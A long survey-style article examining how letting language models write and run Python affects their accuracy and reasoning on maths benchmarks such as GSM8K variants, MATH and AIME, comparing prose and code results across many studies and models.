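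Mixtral's programs often stopped with a runtime error, whereas almost a third of Claude Haiku 4.5's failures were timeouts. Many of the tasks are optimisation problems, and a program that tries every possible solution works on small ones but becomes far too slow as they grow. Haiku may have written such programs more often than the other models, though Tong and colleagues don't say so.

These failures lowered accuracy only slightly on this benchmark. The models' own simulation of a program was right when Python's result was wrong or missing in only 1.6% of cases, so most of the crashes happened on questions the models would have missed anyway. The same crash rate would lower accuracy more on an easy test, because models reasoning in prose would have solved nearly all of the questions where the code crashed.

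A crash signals an error, so the system can prompt the model for a new program, as Stein and colleagues' method does. There is no such warning when a program runs but returns 25% instead of 12.5%.

### GSM8K with new names and numbers

If code mainly removes execution errors, it should help a newer model little on grade-school problems. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on GSM-Symbolic, which gives GSM8K questions new names and numbers but keeps their structure. These changes make it harder for a model to succeed by remembering a question from its training data.

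Kutakh compared prose chain-of-thought and PAL with Step-by-Step Coding (SBSC), in which the model writes code for one step, gets the result and then writes the next step. Kutakh tested all three methods on 1,000 altered questions and the original version of each, with eight worked examples in the prompt.

| Method | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Right on original, wrong on altered | Wrong on original, right on altered |
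|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 97.9 | 96.6 | 18 | 5 |
| PAL | 97.2 | 95.5 | 31 | 14 |
| SBSC | 96.4 | 95.0 | 25 | 11 |

PAL scored 0.7 points lower than prose on the original questions and 1.1 points lower on the altered ones, so it made about a third more errors on both. Altering the question also turned a right answer into a wrong one more often with code than with prose. These differences could be due to chance. Kutakh's test of the last two columns gave a p-value of 0.096, and it treats the three methods as if each had received different questions.

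Much of PAL's deficit comes from a single problem, which appeared in the sample in 11 altered versions. In the problem, Allan has 40 cannolis and twice as much corn. He buys 60 more cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", and the question asks for the total. PAL and SBSC each failed on nine of the versions, and prose failed on two. Without these versions, errors on the altered questions fall from 45 to 36 for PAL, from 50 to 41 for SBSC and from 34 to 32 for prose.

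The question is ambiguous, though Kutakh considers it a clear case of code setting a problem up wrongly when its surface changes. Allan could be buying 40 fewer corns than the 60 cannolis he bought, for a total of 200, or 40 fewer than the 100 cannolis he now has, for a total of 240. Prose solutions may just have used the answer key's reading more often.

In another problem, the answer key appears to be wrong. Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long. Her flowers are 12 inches wide, and she leaves 1.5 feet between plants. She already owns 17 flowers and pays $6 for each new one. All three methods answered about $162 every time, but the key gives $342. Each flower and gap take up 2.5 feet, so about 44 flowers fit and Pat must buy 27, which costs $162. Ignoring the width of the flowers and dividing 111 by 1.5 leads to the key's answer. Kutakh suggests that the model misunderstood the problem, but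 also proposes giving such questions to people to check whether the questions are flawed.

Faults like these matter when accuracy is above 95%. *KisMATH* (2025) reports 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions in a sample of 1,000 from the GSM8K test set. If a similar share of Kutakh's questions are faulty, those faults could account for most of the 21 errors from prose reasoning on the original questions.

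SBSC failed on a question about a man who writes to three pen pals. Each sends him two five-page letters a week, he replies in kind, and a page takes him six minutes to write, so he spends three hours a week writing. On the original version of the question, SBSC answered six hours in all eight runs, while prose and PAL were right every time. Kutakh thinks the model counted both the letters sent and the letters received. Seeing the result of each step didn't help, because each calculation was correct. This one question accounts for 8 of SBSC's 36 errors on the original questions.

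Two features of the experiment may have favored prose over code. GSM-Symbolic was public before Haiku's training data ended, so the model could have seen the altered questions too. Kutakh also began each PAL answer with the first line of a Python function, so the model couldn't reason in words before writing code. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), which re-examines GSM-Symbolic with 20 open-weight models, mentions strict formatting requirements as a possible cause of some models' lower scores.

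Even so, code clearly brought no gain here comparable to the 6.4 points Codex gained on GSM8K. This is probably because Haiku can do this arithmetic in prose, an explanation Kutakh also gives. If so, code can only affect the specification errors, and there is no sign that it reduced them.

### Sentences that don't matter

*GSM-Plus* (2024) tests questions with added sentences containing numbers irrelevant to the answer. According to Kutakh's summary of the results, these sentences lowered the accuracy of program-based methods by 40.6% to 43.9%, compared with 31.8% to 39.4% for prose. When only the numbers in the question changed, accuracy fell slightly less with code (11.8%) than with prose (14.0%).

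A possible explanation is that programs tend to begin by storing the numbers from the question in variables. This helps the model keep track of quantities, but it may also make the model more likely to use an irrelevant number. The two ranges nearly meet, though, so the difference between prose and code may be small for some models.

### Consistent mistakes

In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with altered numbers. They used 1,121 questions from GSM8K and 268 from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with about six altered versions of each question. The last three models in the table are reasoning-trained.

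| Model | GSM8K original: prose (%) | Code (%) | GSM8K altered: prose (%) | Code (%) | MATH altered: prose (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9 | 88.9 | 72.5 | 75.7 | 52.5 | 59.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.9 | 57.6 | 44.6 | 49.2 | 20.5 | 24.4 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.0 | 97.0 | 81.1 | 83.5 | 71.5 | 70.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 93.7 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 55.9 | 45.2 | 36.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.3 | 94.6 | 72.6 | 80.1 | 71.8 | 64.3 |
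| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 97.0 | 96.8 | 73.8 | 77.0 | 67.6 | 66.5 |

Code was less accurate than prose on the original GSM8K questions for all six models, but more accurate on the altered ones for five. This could be because the models had memorized some of the original solutions, which would help them answer in prose. New numbers require calculation, and Python helps with that. On the altered MATH questions, however, code helped only Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

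Zhou and colleagues estimate that the answer key is wrong for about 8% of the altered GSM8K questions and 17% of the altered MATH questions, so a perfect model would score only about 92% and 83%. They say that removing these questions changes the drop in accuracy only modestly. But programs also produced the answers in this key, which could favour code as it did in GSM-Hard. This might partly explain why code did better on altered questions here but not in Kutakh's test.

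Qwen-3-8B's large losses with code may be due to a token limit. Zhou and colleagues let the reasoning-trained models write at most 2,048 tokens, and such a model can easily use that many before it finishes its program.

The gap between a model's accuracy on original and altered questions is used to measure robustness, but it can be misleading when accuracy falls on both. With code, Qwen-3-8B's gap on MATH shrank from 44.6 points to 10.9 because its accuracy on the original questions fell from 89.8% to 47.5%. Its accuracy on the altered questions also fell, by 8.5 points.

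Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned two models, training them further on GSM8K questions with correct Python programs. They repeated the training with placeholders instead of names and numbers, and the results were almost the same. The table compares the models before and after training on the ordinary programs, with all answers written in code. Its last two columns count questions after the answers were automatically rounded.

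| Model | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Gap in points | Right on original, wrong on at least one altered version | Wrong on original and all altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 83.6 | 69.2 | 14.4 | 431 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 88.2 | 74.6 | 13.7 | 213 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B, before | 58.2 | 49.6 | 8.5 | 416 | 158 |
| Mistral-7B, after | 61.0 | 53.7 | 7.4 | 273 | 203 |

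After training, the models behaved more consistently across versions of the same question. The number of times Llama-3.1-8B solved an original question but missed one of its altered versions fell by half, while the number of questions it got wrong in every version more than doubled. Zhou and colleagues looked at 20 consistent failures and found that a model repeated one mistake or a small set of mistakes across the versions.

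They call this "consistency without correctness", which is a little harsh. Accuracy on the altered questions rose by 5.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.0 for Mistral-7B. Accuracy on the original questions rose by nearly as much, so the training didn't close the gap. It seems to have taught the models to use one procedure for each type of question, which was right for most types but wrong every time for some.

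The improvement was also mostly limited to questions similar to the training examples. On the altered MATH questions, accuracy with code fell by 1.0 point for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5 points for Mistral-7B. When the models answered GSM8K questions in prose, their errors hardly changed.

Rounding remained a problem even though the training programs included it. If a shelf holds 8 books and someone has 100, a program that divides 100 by 8 returns 12.5 shelves, when the person needs 13. Automatic rounding raised accuracy on the altered GSM8K questions by about 6 to 8 points, both before and after training. In basic PoT, Python's output goes straight to the scorer, so the model can't round the result after the program runs. A model writing in prose might round it, because the number is already in its context as it finishes its answer.

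### Right answers with weaker reasoning

Scoring only the final answer can also give credit to a solution whose reasoning is incomplete. Suppose the problem is to find the smallest value of n + 100/n for positive whole numbers n. A program can try every n up to 1,000 and report that the smallest value is 20, at n = 10. The answer is correct, but the search doesn't rule out a smaller value beyond 1,000. An algebraic argument can rule this out. The square of √n − 10/√n is never negative, and expanding it shows that n + 100/n is at least 20 for every n.

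Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, studied how often models take this kind of shortcut, which they call "Tool-Induced Myopia". The computational linguistics conference ACL accepted the study for 2026, according to Megagon Labs, where all three work. They used a language model to select 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient, and kept 1,000 for testing. Seven models attempted these with and without their developers' own code interpreters. When they had an interpreter, the models could choose when to run code.

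Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compared the reasoning only in solutions with correct final answers. GPT-5 received a model's two solutions in random order and judged which had fewer logical errors, unsupported assumptions, invalid strategies and calculation mistakes.

| Model | Accuracy without code (%) | Accuracy with code (%) | Point gain | Solution without code judged better (%) | Solution with code judged better (%) |
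|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | −1.3 | 58.6 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 2.4 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 19.3 | 49.0 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 4.4 | 56.0 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 0.8 | 52.7 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 0.3 | 54.6 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 12.5 | 41.3 | 58.6 |

According to the paper's abstract, tools raised accuracy by up to 19.3 points, while solutions without tools won up to 41.5% more often. These figures come from different models. The 19.3-point gain was o4-mini's, and its solutions with code won slightly more often than those without. The 41.5% is from GPT-4.1-mini, whose solutions won 58.6% of the time without code and 41.4% with it. That model's accuracy fell when it could use code.

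The judge preferred solutions without code for five of the seven models. The exceptions, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, gained the most accuracy from code, so the largest accuracy gains didn't come with reasoning that the judge rated worse. The claim that reasoning "consistently deteriorates" is therefore too strong for this measure.

Two other measures were worse with code. GPT-5 also compared each solution with a reference solution to find the share of steps that were missing. This share rose for every model when it had access to code, from 46.2% to 48.8% on average. A separate model, trained on about 800,000 steps labeled for correctness, scored the steps each solution contained. The average score fell from 76.7% to 71.1% with code, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash improved.

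Both measures have weaknesses. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that a solution can leave out a reference step because it takes a different valid route. Without code, GPT-4.1-mini got 93.0% from the step scorer and the much stronger GPT-5 got only 57.5%, which they attribute to the difficulty of scoring long, self-correcting solutions. There may also be a selection effect. Code lets a model solve some problems it would otherwise miss, and these are probably harder. If the average for code includes these solutions, it could fall even if the model reasoned just as well as before.

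The same concern applies to Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' finding that solutions in which the model ran code more often generally did worse on all three measures of reasoning. They conclude that heavier use of the tool weakens the reasoning, but a harder problem may both lead the model to run more code and make a complete argument more difficult. They found that more complex code didn't explain the pattern, but this doesn't rule out the difficulty of the problem.

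They also report that errors shifted from arithmetic towards logic, assumptions and strategy when models used code. The earlier evidence would suggest this shift, because Python removes arithmetic errors and the others then make up a larger share. It doesn't by itself mean that the other errors became more frequent. They found more direct evidence of shortcuts by reading solutions that their measures had flagged as high-risk, about 55% of which showed signs of the problem. That figure doesn't apply to solutions in general, and the benchmark consists of problems chosen to bring out the shortcuts.

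A successful search is often enough for someone who only needs the answer. It is less useful to a reader who wants to check why the answer is right, and a test that scores only final answers won't measure that difference.

### Effects by type of error

The table brings together the errors that code seems to affect and those that it mostly leaves alone.

| Type of error | Effect of code | Evidence |
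|---|---|---|
| Miscalculation with large numbers | Removes many | Codex gained 38 points on GSM-Hard, though the answer key favours code (Gao and colleagues) |
| Miscalculation with small numbers | Little left to remove in newer models | Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97.9% in prose and 97.2% with PAL on GSM8K questions (Kutakh) |
| Mistakes in solving equations | Removes some | Codex gained most on equations and other symbolic work in AQuA (Chen and colleagues) |
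| Wrong values taken from the question | Leaves many | 62% of the PoT failures checked on TAT-QA, including those with both faults (Chen and colleagues) |
| Wrong logic | Leaves many | 48% of the same failures, including those with both faults (Chen and colleagues) |
| Use of irrelevant numbers | May add some | Larger drops with code than with prose on GSM-Plus, as summarised by Kutakh |
| Crashes and timeouts | Adds | 30% of failed programs on 40 algorithmic tasks (Tong and colleagues) |
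| Unrounded or impossible answers | Leaves, and may add when the model never sees the output | Rounding affected 6 to 8 points of accuracy on altered GSM8K questions (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Gaps in the reasoning behind a right answer | May add some, depending on the model | A judge preferred solutions without code for five of seven models (Fatahi Bayat and colleagues) |

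## Models trained to reason with an interpreter

With tool-integrated reasoning, a model can react when a program times out or returns an impossible answer, such as a negative number of cars, which it can't do in basic PoT. Two 2023 projects began training open models along these lines. ToRA taught models to alternate between prose and code, and MAmmoTH trained them on a mixture of prose solutions and programs.

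*R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the model must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time. The model first wrote a depth-first search, which follows one sequence of moves as far as it can before trying another, but the program ran past its 60-second limit. After reading the timeout message, the model wrote a search that tries promising moves first, which returned a list of moves. It then wrote a third program to carry out the moves and confirm that they led to the required stacks.

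When the model writes a complete block of code, software pauses the model, runs the code and adds the output or error message to the model's context. The model then continues until it gives a final answer or reaches the limit on programs, which was eight in this case.

### Rewarding the final answer

Training often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate solutions that mix prose and code, usually written by a stronger model. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts each problem several times with the interpreter running. The reward might be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

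A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. It usually skips the Python interpreter's output, since the model doesn't need to learn to write it.

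The model learns nothing from a problem if its eight attempts are all right or all wrong. Chen, Liu and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they trained models on 107 varied tasks, and ordinary GRPO added only 3.4 points on average. They then estimated the model's chance p of solving each problem and trained first on those with the highest 4p(1 − p), which peaks when the model is right half the time. This raised the gain to 9.3 points.

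A correct attempt earns the same reward whether the program did a long calculation, tried every possibility or confirmed a result the model had already reached in prose. Some researchers add a small penalty for broken code. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, subtracted 0.1 when every program in an attempt failed to run, which raised a small model's best accuracy on AIME 2024 from 37.9% to 43.1%. A penalty of 0.5 made results worse.

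A researcher could measure what code adds by training two copies of a model on the same problems with the same amount of computation and letting only one run code. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes reasoning without tools as a special case with the same reward but no code. The main results of the other studies in this section don't include such a pair trained by reinforcement learning, so their comparisons with prose are less direct.

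### Comparisons with prose

*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 38,000 problems and tested it on AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC23 (an easier competition), 500 problems from MATH and 100 olympiad problems. Li, Tang and colleagues used a similar set of tests but started with models of 1.5 and 32 billion parameters that had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

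In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026) also started with reasoning-trained models, the larger of which was Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They trained it to write one short plan in prose and then do everything else in code. They tested on AIME 2024 to 2026 and two other sets of competition problems, while Chen, Liu and colleagues used 37 reasoning and planning tasks held out from training.

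The table shows average accuracy over each study's tests. "Both ways" means the same model answered with and without an interpreter, with no training in between.

| Comparison | Prose (%) | Code (%) | Point gain | Equal training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, both ways (Bai and colleagues) | 27.3 | 40.2 | 12.9 | Yes |
| Oat-Zero-7B, trained in prose, against Bai and colleagues' model | 39.3 | 52.7 | 13.4 | No, different data and computation |
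| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, both ways (Hwang and colleagues) | 65.0 | 62.6 | −2.4 | Yes |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before and after training with code (Hwang and colleagues) | 65.0 | 78.1 | 13.1 | No, extra training for code only |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, before and after training with code (Li, Tang and colleagues) | 77.5 | 81.8 | 4.3 | No, extra training for code only |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, trained in prose, against Li, Tang and colleagues' 1.5B model | 56.3 | 58.3 | 2.0 | No, different data and computation |
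| GPT-4o, both ways (Chen, Liu and colleagues) | 58.6 | 70.9 | 12.3 | Yes |

Bai and colleagues print 52.4% for their own model, but its five scores average 52.7%.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 3.8 points higher with code than with prose on the MATH problems and 13.8 to 17.7 points higher on the four harder tests. Code removed 15% to 26% of the errors on each of the five tests, so the point gains were larger on the harder tests mostly because the model made more errors there with prose.

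Hwang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B an interpreter without further training, and both did slightly worse. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 32.2% to 29.8%. The margins of error are more than 5 points, so the declines may not be real, but the results show no sign of a benefit. Models that have learned to reason at length in prose may need training with an interpreter before it helps them.

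Hwang and colleagues trained a model to reason with an interpreter. They first had it imitate 12,200 solutions written mostly in code, which lowered its accuracy to 48.1%. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but the same amount of reinforcement learning might also have improved the model's reasoning in prose.

Li, Tang and colleagues' results for small models suggest that much of the gain may come from training rather than from code. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% in prose before training and 58.3% with code afterward, a gain of 10.2 points. But DeepScaleR, which another team trained from the same starting model using reinforcement learning in prose, reached 56.3%. If the two kinds of training were comparable, code would account for only 2.0 of the 10.2 points. They used different data and amounts of computation, so code's true contribution could be higher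 or lower.

The 32-billion-parameter model made 19% fewer errors with an interpreter than in prose. This gain is harder to attribute to extra practice, because it came from only 800 example solutions and no reinforcement learning. However, the full DeepSeek-R1 wrote those examples, and imitating a stronger model might have improved the model's prose reasoning too. ReTool, another method for training models to use code, brought the same model to only 76.6%, slightly below its score in prose.

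ReTool's scores also vary between teams. Qwen3-8B trained with ReTool scored 49.3% on AIME 2025 in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) and 59.2% in Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues' *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026). That 9.9-point difference is larger than several of the gains in the table.

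### A trained 14-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o

Chen, Liu and colleagues' largest model, R1-CI-14B, rose from 44.1% to 72.4% on the 37 tasks. It scored well above GPT-4o reasoning in prose and slightly above GPT-4o with OpenAI's Code Interpreter. Its 28.3-point gain is much larger than the 12.3 points GPT-4o gained with Code Interpreter, but it reflects all of the model's training. R1-CI-14B had imitated GPT-4o's correct solutions and, unlike GPT-4o, had practised on 107 tasks from the same three collections as the test tasks.

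In a fairer test, they also trained the model on 6,500 of GPT-4o's solutions in each of three forms: prose only, prose followed by a single program, and a mixture in which the model could run code several times. The mixture gave the largest improvement, particularly on the 37 new tasks. Of these comparisons, this one is the closest to having a trained prose control, because all three forms used the same number of examples, written by the same model. However, it covers only the supervised stage, and the amount of computation may have differed because solutions with several programs may be longer.

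The result also supports the move away from one program per problem. Basic PoT resembles the single-program version, which improved less than the mixture.

### Shorter answers

Code can save tokens even when it doesn't give the highest accuracy. On the two AIME papers and the olympiad problems, Bai and colleagues' model averaged 34.4% with 1,726 tokens per answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length in prose, averaged 44.7% with 13,831 tokens. The prose model was 10.3 points more accurate but used eight times as many tokens.

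Bai and colleagues also report a near-tie with Qwen3-8B, which scored 33.0% in prose. But they limited its answers to about 10,000 tokens, and the average answer was 9,705 tokens long, so many answers must have hit the limit. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence that short reasoning with code matches long reasoning in prose.

Token use fell less for reasoning-trained models. After Li, Tang and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model on just 30 carefully edited solutions, it used about 30% fewer tokens than when reasoning in prose, with nearly the same average accuracy (77.8% against 77.5%). The 1.5-billion-parameter model used about 50% fewer. Hwang and colleagues' model still used 13,500 tokens per answer, so reasoning in code isn't necessarily brief.

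### Calculation, checking or search

An interpreter could help by calculating exactly, checking results or trying many possibilities. The reward doesn't depend on how the interpreter helped, but some of the experiments separate these three uses.

Li, Tang and colleagues noticed that reasoning-trained models often worked out a result in prose and used Python only to check it. The models also repeated Python's calculations by hand. To discourage both, the researchers edited 30 solutions. They added a reminder to use Python where a tedious calculation began, and a remark that Python's arithmetic needed no checking where a solution expressed doubt about it. They then collected more solutions in this style and trained the 32-billion-parameter model on 830 examples in total.

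This model used code for checking 48.9% of the time. For a model trained without the edits, the paper gives two figures, 68.2% and 82.4%. Much of the checking was probably redundant, since the two models' average accuracy was almost the same, at 81.3% and 81.8%. The model that checked less also used 40% to 50% fewer tokens on AIME 2024.

Payoungkhamdee and colleagues instead had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite ReTool's training solutions to include more checking, backtracking, splitting problems into smaller goals and working backwards from the answer. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and 500 MATH problems.

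| Model | Before training (%) | ReTool (%) | ReTool with added behaviours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.2 | 44.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.8 | 74.0 | 65.6 |

These main results include no model trained in prose, so they can't show how much of ReTool's gain comes from code. They do suggest that checking and related habits help models that lack them. Qwen3-8B already checked its work in at least 96% of its responses on a separate set of symbolic tasks, which left little to add. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues suspect that the rewritten solutions hurt it by making its answers much shorter and removing words such as "wait" and "check" that accompany careful reasoning. But forcing Qwen3-8B to continue with the word "check" twice before it wrote code changed its accuracy by at most one point in each of six task categories.

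In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a model used search to solve a problem from AIME 2026. The task was to count the integers up to 100 that equal a + b + ab for two different positive integers a and b. The model noted that this expression equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, then wrote a program that tried every pair and found 70 values. Four more programs checked the result in different ways, and none changed it.

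The arithmetic here is easy, but the program made it unnecessary to find a short argument that also gives the answer. Each integer plus 1 must be a product of two different whole numbers greater than 1. Of the 100 numbers from 2 to 101, this rules out the 26 primes and the squares 4, 9, 25 and 49, which leaves 70.

In an example from Bai and colleagues, Python did much less. The problem was to find the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers. The model worked in prose until it had 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ, whose maximum is √(324² + 432²). It used Python only to calculate that this equals 540.

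Using code substantially improved the performance of Bai and colleagues' models in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but helped little in geometry. Problems in number theory and combinatorics often allow a program to try every case, while a geometry problem may first need the right construction. Search therefore probably accounts for much of the gain on competition problems, where the answers are often small whole numbers. Search also depends on exact calculation, since a model working in prose would have to write out thousands of cases without a mistake. Checking work with code seems to matter less for models that already check their work in prose.

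This judgement rests on examples and indirect comparisons. A better test would give some models full Python and others only a calculator that can't run loops, then train both groups the same way.

### Errors that the model can see

Reading the interpreter's output doesn't reveal every error. Bai and colleagues' model made 960 attempts at AIME problems, and in 36.0% of the attempts it got wrong, its programs had all run without an error. Their counts also imply that the model was right in about 49% of attempts where every program ran and 26% of those where at least one failed. Crashes may not explain the whole difference, because harder problems may cause both crashes and wrong answers.

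Hwang and colleagues found that their model still reached the right answer in 64% to 69% of attempts that began with one, two or three failed programs. ASTER-4B, which started from the same model but alternates between prose and code, did so in 52.1% of attempts after one failure and 18.5% after five. Hwang and colleagues' model was also more accurate overall (78.1% against 73.8%). Because the two teams used similar training, these results are some evidence that a model doesn't need prose between its programs.

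They also report that 99.2% of their model's final answers appeared in a program's output. This doesn't prove that Python computed the answers, because a program can print a number the model has already found. The model can also reason in the program's comments, as in the AIME example, where it explained why a loop could stop early.

### From small open models to the strongest systems

Small open models are useful for studying how training with an interpreter works because researchers can retrain them and inspect every step of their reasoning. The size of the gain may differ in larger models, which reason better in prose but also write better programs. A stronger model may also be able to reason its way to an answer that a small model has to search for.

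Because of cost, Li, Tang and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning on their 32-billion-parameter model, and Hwang and colleagues trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters. Developers of the strongest systems can afford much more training, but Li, Tang and colleagues note that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it taught o3 and o4-mini to use code. For such systems, developers' own scores with and without Python are more direct evidence than these smaller studies.

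Hwang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, which has nearly 60 times as many parameters and averaged 75.2% in prose. This may mean that code can make up for size on competition problems, but the margins of error overlap, and the limit of 32,000 tokens per answer may have cut off some of the larger model's reasoning. The gains from training with code didn't extend to GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where the smaller model averaged 66.3% before training and 66.5% after.

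## Reasoning-trained models on competition mathematics, with and without Python

Many developers test their reasoning-trained models on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and some publish scores both with and without Python. These pairs show most directly what code adds to large commercial models, because the same model answers the same questions both ways. OpenAI had trained its models to use Python before testing them. Hwang and colleagues gave small Qwen3 models an interpreter without such training, and those models gained nothing.

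### Paired scores

OpenAI (2025) reported in its announcement of o3 and o4-mini that the models scored 98.4% and 99.5% on AIME 2025 when they could run Python. Without tools, they scored 88.9% and 92.7%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025).

The table lists the pairs by release date. "Prose" means the model had no interpreter. OpenAI's scores are for high reasoning effort, a setting that makes a model reason longer before answering.

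| Model | Released | Exam | Prose (%) | With Python (%) | Point gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | AIME 2024 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 3.6 | 43% |
| o3 | April 2025 | AIME 2025 | 88.9 | 98.4 | 9.5 | 86% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | AIME 2024 | 93.4 | 98.7 | 5.3 | 80% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 99.5 | 6.8 | 93% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | AIME 2025 | 91.7 | 98.8 | 7.1 | 86% |
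| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | AIME 2024 | 95.8 | 96.6 | 0.8 | 19% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | AIME 2025 | 92.5 | 97.9 | 5.4 | 72% |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | AIME 2024 | 92.1 | 96.0 | 3.9 | 49% |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | AIME 2025 | 91.7 | 98.7 | 7.0 | 84% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | AIME 2025 | 94.6 | 99.6 | 5.0 | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AIME 2025 | 87.0 | 100.0 | 13.0 | 100% |
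| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | AIME 2025 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 5.0 | 100% |

The scores for the two gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Google DeepMind published the scores for Gemini 3 Pro and, for comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For o3 and o4-mini on AIME 2024, the prose scores come from a table in *AgentMath* (2025) and the scores with tools come from an OpenAI chart.

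The pairs of scores for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are less reliable. GPT-5's score with Python comes from Wizwand's *Mathematics on AIME Art of Problem Solving 2025 2026 (Score)*, a page that collects other people's results. Grok 4's score with tools comes from *AgentMath*, and its prose score comes from a blog post by Runbear, a software company.

OpenAI warned readers not to compare the Python results for o3 and o4-mini with those of models without tools, because a computer "meaningfully reduces the difficulty" of the exam. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) repeats the warning. The warning is sound for ranking different models, but one model's scores with and without tools can still be compared, as OpenAI did when it credited tools with improving o3's score.

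On AIME 2025, a model's gain from Python follows its error rate in prose more closely than its release date. Every model scored at least 97.9% with Python, so each gain is close to the model's prose error rate. Gemini 3 Pro gained only 5.0 points, from 95.0% to 100%. The gains don't fall steadily over time, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the most and Anthropic released it five months after o3.

OpenAI labels the gpt-oss results "with tools", and it trained these models to use a web browser as well as Python. If the browser was on, the models could have looked up the answers to a published exam. That seems unlikely to explain the gain, since o3 and o4-mini gained about as much on AIME 2025, and OpenAI specifies that o4-mini had a Python interpreter.

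### Thirty questions

AIME has 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 points, and GPT-5's gain of 5.0 points equals one and a half questions. If a model has a 95% chance of solving each question, its score on a single run has a standard deviation of about 4 points, and it will get a perfect score about one time in five. Averaging eight runs reduces the standard deviation to about 1.4 points.

Two results from the evaluation company LayerLens illustrate the problem. GPT-5 scored 96.7% in *GPT-5 on AIME 2025* and 90.0% in *GPT-5 (high) on AIME 2025*, equivalent to 29 and 27 questions out of 30. The high setting should reason for longer, but it scored 6.7 points lower, a difference larger than GPT-5's gain from Python.

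OpenAI seems to have run the gpt-oss models eight times, because nearly all of their AIME scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 240. If so, gpt-oss-120b's gain of 0.8 points on AIME 2024 amounts to two more correct answers, and its gain of 5.4 points on AIME 2025 to 13 more.

Repeated runs can't correct for an unusual set of questions. All four OpenAI models with scores on both exams gained more from Python on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, and o3 gained nearly three times as much. The models may have seen some of the 2024 answers during training, which would raise their scores without Python and shrink the gain on that exam. The gpt-oss models have a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, after AIME 2024 but before AIME 2025.

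But all four models also scored lower on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025 when they had tools, and memorised answers can't explain that. The 2024 exam may contain a question or two that Python doesn't help much with, which would be enough to cause most of the difference on a 30-question exam.

### What happens when the same model reasons for longer

The gpt-oss models have low, medium and high reasoning effort settings, and OpenAI tested each with and without tools. If long reasoning makes Python unnecessary, the gain from using it should shrink as effort rises.

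| Model and exam | Effort | Prose (%) | With tools (%) | Point gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2024 | Low | 56.3 | 75.4 | 19.1 | 44% |
| | Medium | 80.4 | 87.9 | 7.5 | 38% |
| | High | 95.8 | 96.6 | 0.8 | 19% |
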